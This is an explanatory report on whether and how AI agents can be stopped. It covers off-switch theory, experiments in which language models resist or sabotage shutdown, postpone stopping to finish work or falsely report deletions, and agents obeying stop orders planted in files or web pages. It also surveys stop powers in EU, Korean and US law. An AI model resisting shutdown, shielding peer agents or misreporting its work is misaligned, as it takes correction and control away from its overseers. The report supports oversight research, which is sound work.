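OpenAI has since set faster targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a tool to halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task, and is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An unannounced drill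 would show whether the whole process takes about an hour.

If companies regularly stopped every hidden agent within minutes during drills, it would be hard to argue that hosted systems are too scattered to stop. If a few agents always kept running for days, lawmakers would have good reason to require slower backups, such as expiring permissions. Drills would provide little evidence about private servers whose owners refuse to cooperate, because criminals will not take part. Researchers could at least build a small volunteer network and record how many of its computers they had to switch off before the model stopped working.

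## Will agents obey a stop, and only from the right person?

A stop command can fail even if it reaches every agent. If the software around an agent lets the model decide whether to stop, the model may read the command and carry on with its task. It may also stop for anyone who asks, so a rival glove supplier could halt the clinics' purchasing with an email. Researchers have mostly worried about disobedience, and they studied it mathematically long before they could test it on language models.

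### Why an agent might accept an off-switch

An agent that is not running cannot finish its task, so almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid shutdown. The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes an agent with a reason to accept shutdown. This agent wants what its human overseer wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or veto the action.

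Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The agent's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a well-informed human, who vetoes the action only if it is harmful: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human knows something the agent doesn't. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) restates the general result that an agent that completely trusts the human's judgement never does better by acting alone, and strictly prefers to wait if there is any chance the action is harmful.

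The result is weaker when the human makes mistakes and the agent is confident, so the off-switch gives the least protection against an agent that is confident and mistaken. If the human chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off if the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the agent acts without permission if it expects the human to be wrong more than about 2% of the time.

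Agrawal and colleagues work out the exact boundary for a human who errs more often when the choice is close. If the agent's estimate of the action's value is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is, the agent waits only when

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β.

Halving the agent's uncertainty shrinks that range to a quarter of its width. Outside the range, the agent acts if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. The game also assumes that the agent shares the human's aims. An agent that cared only about completing orders would gain nothing from the human's veto.

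Agents that would each ask for approval when acting alone may not ask when other agents are also active. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can veto either. If both campaigns run, they share one budget. Each agent expects its own campaign to do well (+0.48) and the other to lose money (−0.48). If the other agent is switched off, each slightly prefers to ask the manager. When both agents are running, both launch without asking because the manager might approve only the other agent's campaign.

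The example is finely balanced because a lone agent prefers asking by only about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem under several other ways of combining the payoffs, but not when the payoffs are simply added. For the clinics, two agents sharing a budget would be a greater concern than two with separate jobs. The model also assumes that agents decide at the same time and cannot communicate, whereas real coordinated agents exchange messages constantly.

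### Learning about the switch

Repeated interruptions might also teach an agent to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, someone shuts it down and brings it inside. A robot that learns by trial and error may come to expect less reward from going outside, and stay indoors on dry days too.

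Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. They proved that Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, already has this property, and that a similar method called Sarsa gains it with a small change. Q-learning rates an action by the best move available afterwards, even if the agent is stopped before making that move, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. But the proof covers agents that learn from interruptions they have experienced. A language model may have read a great deal about shutdown before it starts work, and can react to a single warning.

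Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, is less optimistic about agents that plan ahead. *The Shutdown Problem* considers a button that sends a signal making the agent shut down immediately, which would be enough if the button always worked and stayed under human control. Thornley proved three theorems about when an agent would interfere with it:

1. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it.
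2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and a more patient agent will accept higher costs.

All three depend on assumptions about how the agent's preferences fit together. Thornley proposes dropping one of these assumptions and building an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. The clinics' purchasing agent would prefer a morning buying the right gloves to a morning buying the wrong ones. It would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at five, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay the stop. Thornley and colleagues have begun testing ways to train language models to have such preferences.

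### How often models disobey

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the best-known experiment, tested thirteen language models. The researchers gave each model simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished, and recorded whether the model interfered with the shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials, the rate of interference varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. In the worst case, a model interfered 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where companies usually put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

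These models date from 2025, and the shutdown mechanism was on a computer they could control, which a careful operator would avoid. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models. It took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, added a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding software to check the request's digital signature. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with a coding agent. The study used six versions of the request and ran 63,000 tests in all.

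Models disobeyed in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the real sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had rates of 0.3% or lower in all three settings. These results do not show that newer models have improved on earlier ones, because a model that cannot reach the switch cannot interfere with it.

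Even a low rate of disobedience matters in a large group. If each of 85 agents had a 3.6% chance of disobeying a stop, about three would keep running on average, and the chance that all 85 stopped would be about 4%. Even at 0.3%, more than one stop in five would leave at least one agent running. These figures assume that the agents decide independently, but agents that use the same model may well obey or disobey together.

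Unfinished work was one of the most common reasons the models gave for disobeying. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly gone, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed that the order was genuine but still postponed stopping because it had not submitted its finished work. In the real sessions, about 61% of disobedient responses came after the software had confirmed the signature. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's disobedience rate on SWE-bench fits this explanation, rising from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end.

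The wording of a stop order affects how often the model disobeys it. On all three sets of recordings, the model disobeyed least often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. In the real sessions, it disobeyed 0.3% of the time with that wording, compared with 2.7% for a plain "stop now". An operator could therefore cancel the task as well as stop the agent, so that the agent has nothing left to finish.

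Operators should also watch what an agent does after a stop order. In the benchmark tests, most of the models that disobeyed never said they were refusing or postponing. They issued the next command for the task, so a monitor looking for refusals would have missed them.

The tests ended at the model's answer, so a reply of "stop" does not prove that a working agent would have shut down. They also do not cover an agent that talks its operator out of sending the order. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged the benchmark transcripts almost certain to be tests, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The judges gave the real sessions an average of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 they gave genuine customer conversations. Four of the seven models never disobeyed in the real sessions, in 3,000 tests each, which is better evidence than their benchmark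 results.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) tested more broadly whether agents choose harmful actions in ordinary workplace situations when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In situations that gave them a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, the 21 agents did something harmful, such as deceiving people or leaking private data, in 15.8% of cases. This rate measures harmful actions, not refusals to shut down. The average across all motives was higher, at 20.9%, and the rate reached 26.0% in situations that tempted agents to take shortcuts, so pressure to get the job done seems to cause more harm than the threat of shutdown.

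### Agents that protect one another

Agents also interfere with shutdowns when they have no work to finish, so unfinished work cannot be the full explanation. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford put several agents together, told them only to explore their surroundings, and let them discover that one of the group was about to be shut down. Agents sabotaged the shutdown in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to a report on the study in the German trade publication etailment, *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026).

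Sabotage was more common in larger groups and when the shutdown looked permanent. It was less common when the agent due to be shut down was a stranger to the group. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it. Describing shutdown as routine also reduced it considerably, and an unrelated task stopped almost all sabotage.

That last result makes the headline figure less alarming for the clinics, whose agents are nearly always busy. But etailment reports that the rate rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. Operators should therefore be wary of asking one agent to shut down another from the same group. If the clinics' orchestrator decides to stop its sub-agents, ordinary software should carry out the order and check that they have stopped.

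### Agents that stop for the wrong person

An agent that stops whenever a message tells it to will never disobey a stop order, but anyone who can get a message to it can shut it down. To test for this, Biyani and colleagues planted a stop order, which agents should ignore, in files and database results that the agents read while working on Terminal-Bench tasks. The table compares these results with those for genuine orders on the same benchmark. The signature check was available only for the genuine orders in the second column.

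| Model | Disobeyed genuine orders, with signature check | Disobeyed genuine orders, without it | Stopped for planted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

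Without a signature, most models did well at either obeying genuine orders or rejecting false ones, but not both. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine order but stopped for most of the false ones, while Qwen rejected every false order and ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek did reasonably well at both, although 32 false orders per model is a small sample. Fable 5's disobedience rate fell from 23% to zero when it could check the signature, so much of that disobedience may have been sensible caution.

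An attacker can also keep trying. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for 12 of the 32 planted orders. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, five attempts would stop it at least once about 90% of the time.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in agents that had their own email accounts, access to a chat service and permission to change files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead them. Rzeczpospolita's *„Agent chaosu”. Eksperyment pokazał niebezpieczne zachowania AI* reports that an impostor only had to change their display name to the owner's. An agent made no further check before obeying an order to destroy itself or handing over control of its files.

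In another case, someone who did not own the agent asked it to delete a secret message. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its owner's whole mail server, destroying the correspondence and disabling itself. The News International's *AI that feels ‘guilty’?*, relaying a Wired report on what appears to be the same research, describes agents that disabled themselves after pressure and harsh criticism, without anyone using a false name.

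### Stopping a stranger's agent with words

Some researchers want to use this weakness for defence. The owner of a malicious agent will not send it a stop order, but a website that the agent visits could display one. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests this idea with KILLBENCH, a benchmark of 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or looking for weaknesses in a website. The researchers placed a message on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped before doing any harm.

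The two most effective kinds of message were a direct command to stop and an argument that the model's task was illegitimate, which an algorithm had refined over many attempts. Excluding agents that refused before seeing the message, each stopped just under half of the agents on average. The refined argument's highest rate was 98%, against an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could see images. A plain legal warning stopped about 23% on average.

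A determined attacker could prevent most of these stops. When the agent's own instructions included an order to ignore such messages, the refined message stopped only 16% of agents and the direct command about 8%. All of these figures apply only when the agent reads the message, so the rates on real websites would probably be lower. Each combination also ran only once.

The messages also stopped harmless agents. An agent using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of its legitimate tasks with no message, 22% with the refined message, and under 1% with the direct command. Lee and colleagues suggest showing the messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. If the marketplace did this, it would still turn away most of the clinics' legitimate orders.

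A website's stop message and an impostor's order both work only if an agent obeys text from a stranger. If developers teach their models to ignore such text, agents will become harder to hijack, but websites' stop messages will no longer work. A website that wants to block agents would do better to refuse their credentials.

### Letting software check the order

A model that decides for itself whether to stop must judge who sent the order and whether stopping is a good idea. The experiments show models getting each of these judgements wrong. A signature helps establish who sent the order, but only if something checks the signature. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, suspicion was the most common reason for disobeying, but few of the suspicious models used the signature check available to them.

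Ordinary software should therefore check the signature and carry out the stop, as in Howlett's design. The model can still help the system reach a safe state. For the clinics' ordering agent, a stop might go like this:

1. The software checks that the order is genuine and comes from someone with authority over the agent or the job. It discards a false order before the model sees it.
2. It blocks new purchases but still allows payments and cancellations for orders already in progress.
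3. It tells the model that the session will end in 60 seconds and asks it to finish or reverse its current step.
4. After 60 seconds, it ends the process and cancels the credentials, whether or not the model has finished.
5. It asks the payment company and the marketplace when they last heard from the agent.

The last step matters because agents can be wrong about what they have done. Rzeczpospolita reports that agents in *Agents of Chaos* often said they had finished a job, such as deleting confidential data, when they had not.

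Orders can still reach the model by other routes, such as an email or a web page. A sensible rule would have the agent pass any such order to the software and hold off spending until the software has checked it. The software would have to limit these pauses, or a rival could keep the clinics' agents idle by sending a false order every few minutes.

Obedience still matters even with careful design of this kind. An agent trying to keep running could look for flaws in the software, as OpenAI's agents did in July for a different purpose. Perez, whose project reviewed about 130 sources, finds real progress on the problem of resistance but no robust solution. An obedient model and software that does not depend on its obedience can each serve as a backup if the other fails.

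### What developers ask of their models

Microsoft's September 2026 draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must let a task fail if the only way to finish it is to get around the rules. Kimi's reason for postponing would not be acceptable under this code. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and expects a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

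OpenAI leaves more to the model's judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises OpenAI's rules around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and an instruction is "ordinarily" the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

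The two approaches could lead to different behaviour if the stock manager ordered a stop on the day before a surgery ran out of gloves. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent must simply stop. OpenAI's emphasis on oversight should lead to the same result, but only if the model recognises the order as oversight rather than as one of several clues to what the manager wants. Treating instructions as clues is useful in ordinary work, where people often give instructions they have not thought through, but in an emergency the model can use it to justify finishing the job.

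In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, and to object openly instead of resisting if it disagrees. Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. Fable 5's results are consistent with that advice. It stopped for only one false order, but it also ignored many genuine orders that it could not verify.

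Written rules influence a model only as far as training makes it follow them. A general instruction to avoid unethical behaviour has even less influence. When Chen and colleagues added one to GPT-4.1, its rate of harmful actions fell only from 20% to 17%, because the instruction prevented some harmful actions but led to others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train the rules out of it. Microsoft could test whether its code works by sending a model the same stop orders, including some from impostors, before and after training it on the code.

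## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence?

A signature can prove who sent a stop order, but not that the sender had the right to send it. The stock manager, the procurement firm, a California official and a foreign regulator might all send the ordering agent genuine stop orders, and its software would need a rule, set by a contract or by law, for choosing among them.

Perez argues that a law on stopping any machine must settle four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. For an escalator the answers are simple, because anyone who sees a danger may press the button. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, only the first question had a clear answer, because the company could cut off access. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards as evidence. Anthropic replied that the method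 was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for answers in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the same 1,400 cases. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, so the case of a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one hit a small child appears as "no stop".

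The other 241 cases mostly ended because an institution acted:

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A regulator's or government's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

Among the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had one available and did not use it in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. In 506 of those, or 80%, it was legal authority, and in 126 it was technology. Quoted alone, those totals suggest that the problem is mainly a legal one. The October version of the study breaks them down, and the answer turns out to depend on the harm and the system:

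| Type of case | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems (also counted above) | 5 | 30 |

The last row is the most relevant to coordinated agents, but it is based on only 35 cases. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and just six involved software agents. A car that cannot detect a white lorry against a bright sky has a different problem from a purchasing agent whose operator kept no list of its helpers. The data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system resisting a stop.

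The legal figure depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez had the models treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove such content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez's own test reclassifies only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, which lowers the share to 68%.

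The 80% rate of "no stop" has problems too. The database relies on public reports, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to be reported. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The study is good evidence that institutions stop harmful systems more often than built-in switches do, but weak evidence about what a group of software agents would need.

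### What the law can stop

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, and one law each from Vietnam and California. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. If those are counted as one, the result is seven out of 28, which is still low.

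Only the EU's law, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. California's rule requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-made content. But no AI law sets a deadline for an American developer to halt agents in the middle of a break-in.

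None of the seven covers the servers that agents run on, the chips or the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and sends its owner false logs, and the model's developer has no control over it. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the government's realistic route would be a court order. Even a lawful power cut might fail, because in two recent events backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

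### The EU's stop button

The AI Act divides the job of stopping a system among several parties, including the "provider", which is usually the company that developed the system, and the "deployer", which operates it.

| Article | Who acts, and when | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The provider must let a human overseer halt the system in a safe state | Who may order the overseer to do so, and what a safe state is |
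| 20 | A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | Whether anyone checks that the system has stopped |
| 26(5) | An operator with reason to think that normal use is risky must suspend its own use | How it would discover the risk, and what happens to other operators |
| 79 | A national authority that finds a risk can demand correction, withdrawal or recall, and act itself if the operator does not | What happens in the meantime, which can be up to 15 working days |
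| 80 | An authority can challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk | How to stop an agent that really is outside the high-risk group |
| 81 | Once the EU finds a national measure justified, every member state must restrict the system | How to coordinate an immediate halt |
| 82 | An authority can demand action against a system that obeys the Act but is still dangerous | Whether the authority can order anyone to use the stop button |

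Under the EU AI Act, authorities can recall a system that is already running, because the Act defines recall to include disabling a system's use. But no public authority can invoke the stop button in Article 14. If three companies run parts of one system, the Act requires them to inform one another and the authorities, but it does not specify who should stop first.

Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer must then cooperate so that the new provider can show the system meets the rules, but is not explicitly required to help stop it.

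Many agents will fall outside the high-risk rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are high-risk only if they serve as safety components of regulated products or work in listed areas such as education and justice. Buying gloves probably does not qualify, so the company that supplies the clinics' agents might never be required to give them a stop button.

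The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14, 20 and 26, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to Perez, Article 82 applies from 2 August 2026. A national authority may therefore be able to act against a dangerous system more than a year before its provider has to supply a way to halt it.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

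Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to a public stop order. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

An agency can use this power before anyone has been hurt. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it was never required to build. The law names no lead agency, and its article on shutdown does not explain what counts as good cause. It also covers only physical harm, so an official would need some other power to stop agents that were emptying bank accounts.

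Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fill these gaps. After an investigation, the minister may order a company to stop breaking its safety duties. The law also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work. Vietnam's rules are clearer about who is responsible for stopping a system. In a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agency can order a suspension when necessary.

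### Who may give the order

Authority in the United States is even more scattered. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge. According to Perez, none of the five was involved when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic a week later. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion from the episode that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

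States may soon have their own power to order a shutdown. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom accuses the federal government of an "abject failure" to create meaningful oversight. His state's November report proposes an emergency shutdown power. Suppose California ordered a developer to halt a model that federal agencies were using to defend their networks. A valid federal law would override a conflicting state law, but Congress has passed no law on stopping AI, so a court would have to rely on general principles while the emergency continued.

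California could more easily defend an order limited to users in the state. Developers can sort users by location better than by nationality, though a coordinated group may have agents in several states. Congress could prevent much of this trouble by stating whose order prevails and requiring each government to notify the other before acting.

Some critics don't want officials or companies to control the switch. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) reports that Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control of their software, opposes such centralised power even when an independent organisation checks the switch. Christine Hall, who wrote the article, takes him to mean that only the user should be able to activate it. That rule would protect the clinics from a distant official's mistake, but it would not stop a user from making the agents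 attack somebody. Users should be able to stop their own agents, but letting anyone else stop them can be justified only by danger to other people.

### What evidence is enough

A rule can set the trigger for a stop in advance or leave it to somebody's judgement. American stock exchanges set theirs in advance. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading normally pauses for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Nobody has to explain the fall before trading stops, and an official cannot use the rule to punish one company.

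Gardhouse and colleagues give reasons to doubt that rules fixed in advance suit agents. In their view, the AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Both assumptions may be false for an agent that adapts and acts over long periods. They describe an agent that ran an office vending machine, sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, the system gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

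Preset triggers can work for unforeseen events if they measure effects that many failures share, such as money spent, files deleted or new agents started. Probably nobody would have written a rule about live fish beforehand, but a limit on losses could still have paused the shop, just as an exchange can pause trading without knowing why prices are falling.

For coordinated agents, the limit has to apply to the whole group. If each agent may spend €500 an hour without review, 20 agents spending €400 each can spend €8,000 an hour without triggering a review. Harm can also build up through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor that followed the sequence of steps detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

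Some dangers are hard to define with a number. An agent that has secretly obtained a hospital's passwords, for example, may have spent nothing and deleted nothing. In such cases officials need a general standard, such as Korea's "imminent harm to life", and must judge whether the evidence meets it. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would instead make them wait until a defined incident occurs. This gives companies more certainty, but the stop may come too late.

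It also matters who decides whether a system has crossed a threshold. A share index is public, while a developer's test results usually are not. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI had written the threshold and run the tests, and it also chose the response. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

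Most alarms about rare dangers will be false. Preset triggers are therefore best suited to short, reversible constraints, and a wide shutdown should require a reasoned decision. To gain time for that decision, Perez suggests that the law could require a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect for some actions. A bank might hold a large transfer before settling it, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable for a few days.

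### Whose knowledge counts

The person who notices a danger often has no power to act on it. California addressed this problem in its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

AI laws rely much more on the provider, the company that made the system. Under the EU's AI Act, a member of the public can complain to an authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. An operator that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first and the authorities afterwards. The operator can suspend only its own use of the system, even if it is right about the incident.

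The provider has the most information and often the most to lose from a stop. It may also depend on evidence that an AI system can corrupt. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that advanced systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments while being capable of hiding evidence. The policy says such assessments should meet very high standards, but Perez considers this response inadequate for the problem.

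He would let operators see the provider's test procedures, have serious incidents reported to the provider and the authority at the same time, and require the authority to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators could also inspect models and challenge the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept embedded evaluators, but that arrangement is voluntary. California and Connecticut protect certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks, so inside information can also come from them.

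In the clinics' case, a glove supplier might be the first to notice an order ten times the usual size. Letting suppliers stop the purchasing agent would invite abuse by rivals, but a supplier's report could trigger a one-hour hold on the payment and a question to the stock manager. Physical danger justifies giving more power to whoever is nearby. Perez imagines an agent letting an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account, and he would require a manual control that works without a password.

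### Appeals and the cost of a mistake

An emergency order usually takes effect before a court can hear the case. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its models in June, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. American law can allow this if a hearing follows soon enough. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt surface mining immediately, partly because mine operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

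Existing safety laws offer several models. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to order it. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is impracticable. Perez favours direct orders for AI infrastructure. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and lapse after a short period unless the government made a fresh case for it. Those affected could ask for prompt review.

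A court ruling against a stop order may not keep officials from issuing a similar one. A judge blocked the 2010 ban on deepwater drilling because the ban treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge found the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because his order had covered only the first ban. An AI law could prevent this by forbidding officials to reissue a cancelled order without new evidence.

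The laws in Perez's survey also leave open who pays for a wrongful stop, and the answer will affect how quickly companies act. Suppose a cloud company sees a 30% chance that a customer's agents are attacking hospitals. Suspending an innocent customer would cost that customer €100,000, and a real attack would cost the hospitals €1 million. On average, a suspension prevents €300,000 of harm and causes €70,000 of wrongful losses, so it is worthwhile. But if the company must compensate an innocent customer and owes the hospitals nothing, it loses €70,000 on average by acting and nothing by waiting.

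A law could protect companies that carry out a lawful order or act in good faith on recorded evidence, and could use public money to compensate innocent customers. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could use a stop to damage a competitor. Signed orders would make deliberate misuse easier to punish, because they identify who ordered the stop. Anyone near an escalator can press its stop button, and Perez notes that it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did.

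### Orders that take effect abroad

The June order cut off users in Britain without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. A British hospital that lost access to the model would have had no obvious way to make its case in Washington beforehand. Britain has similar export powers under a 2002 law, but they are mainly meant to keep risky technology from leaving the country, so they are poorly suited to stopping a system at home.

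Courts disagree about whether such orders should apply worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove certain search results globally, while the EU's top court declined to require this in a privacy case. A developer could face the same conflict if one country ordered a global shutdown and another required it to keep serving a hospital.

Governments have more control over what enters their own markets. The EU's Act applies to any company that sells AI systems there, wherever it is based. China's 2023 rules provide for technical measures against foreign services that break them. Either approach can protect local users while the agents keep running elsewhere.

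Stopping the agents everywhere takes cooperation. After the Conficker worm began spreading worldwide in 2008, security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The channel could help a victim find the operator of an attacking agent, which took days in July even though both companies were American. But the channel does not commit either country to stopping the agent once the other has found it.

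### Permission to start again

None of the laws Perez examined specifies who may let a stopped AI system run again, or on what evidence. Aviation has a better procedure, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The US regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft needed a specified set of corrections before it could fly. The return depended only on showing that the known risk was gone, whether or not the accident investigation was complete.

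Access to Anthropic's models was restored in a similar way, though no statute required it. The company trained a filter to block the method that had worried the government, the government checked the filter, and access returned in stages.

Perez's expiring orders require the government to keep showing that the danger remains, while aviation's open-ended ban requires a grounded airline to show that its aircraft are safe. The two could work in sequence. An early order based on thin evidence would lapse within days unless the government supported it with more evidence. Once an investigation had confirmed a fault, the system would stay off until someone independent of the developer certified the repair.

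A repair may also fail to prevent the next fault, as OpenAI's did in July. A cautious restart would begin with a few agents and limited permissions, and add more only if nothing unexpected happened.

The clinics would need to clear out old work before switching anything back on. If their system had been off for three weeks, the timed job might try to send all three missed Friday orders at once. The stock manager should delete those orders, issue new credentials, and let the agents buy for one surgery, with a limit on quantities, before letting them buy for the rest.
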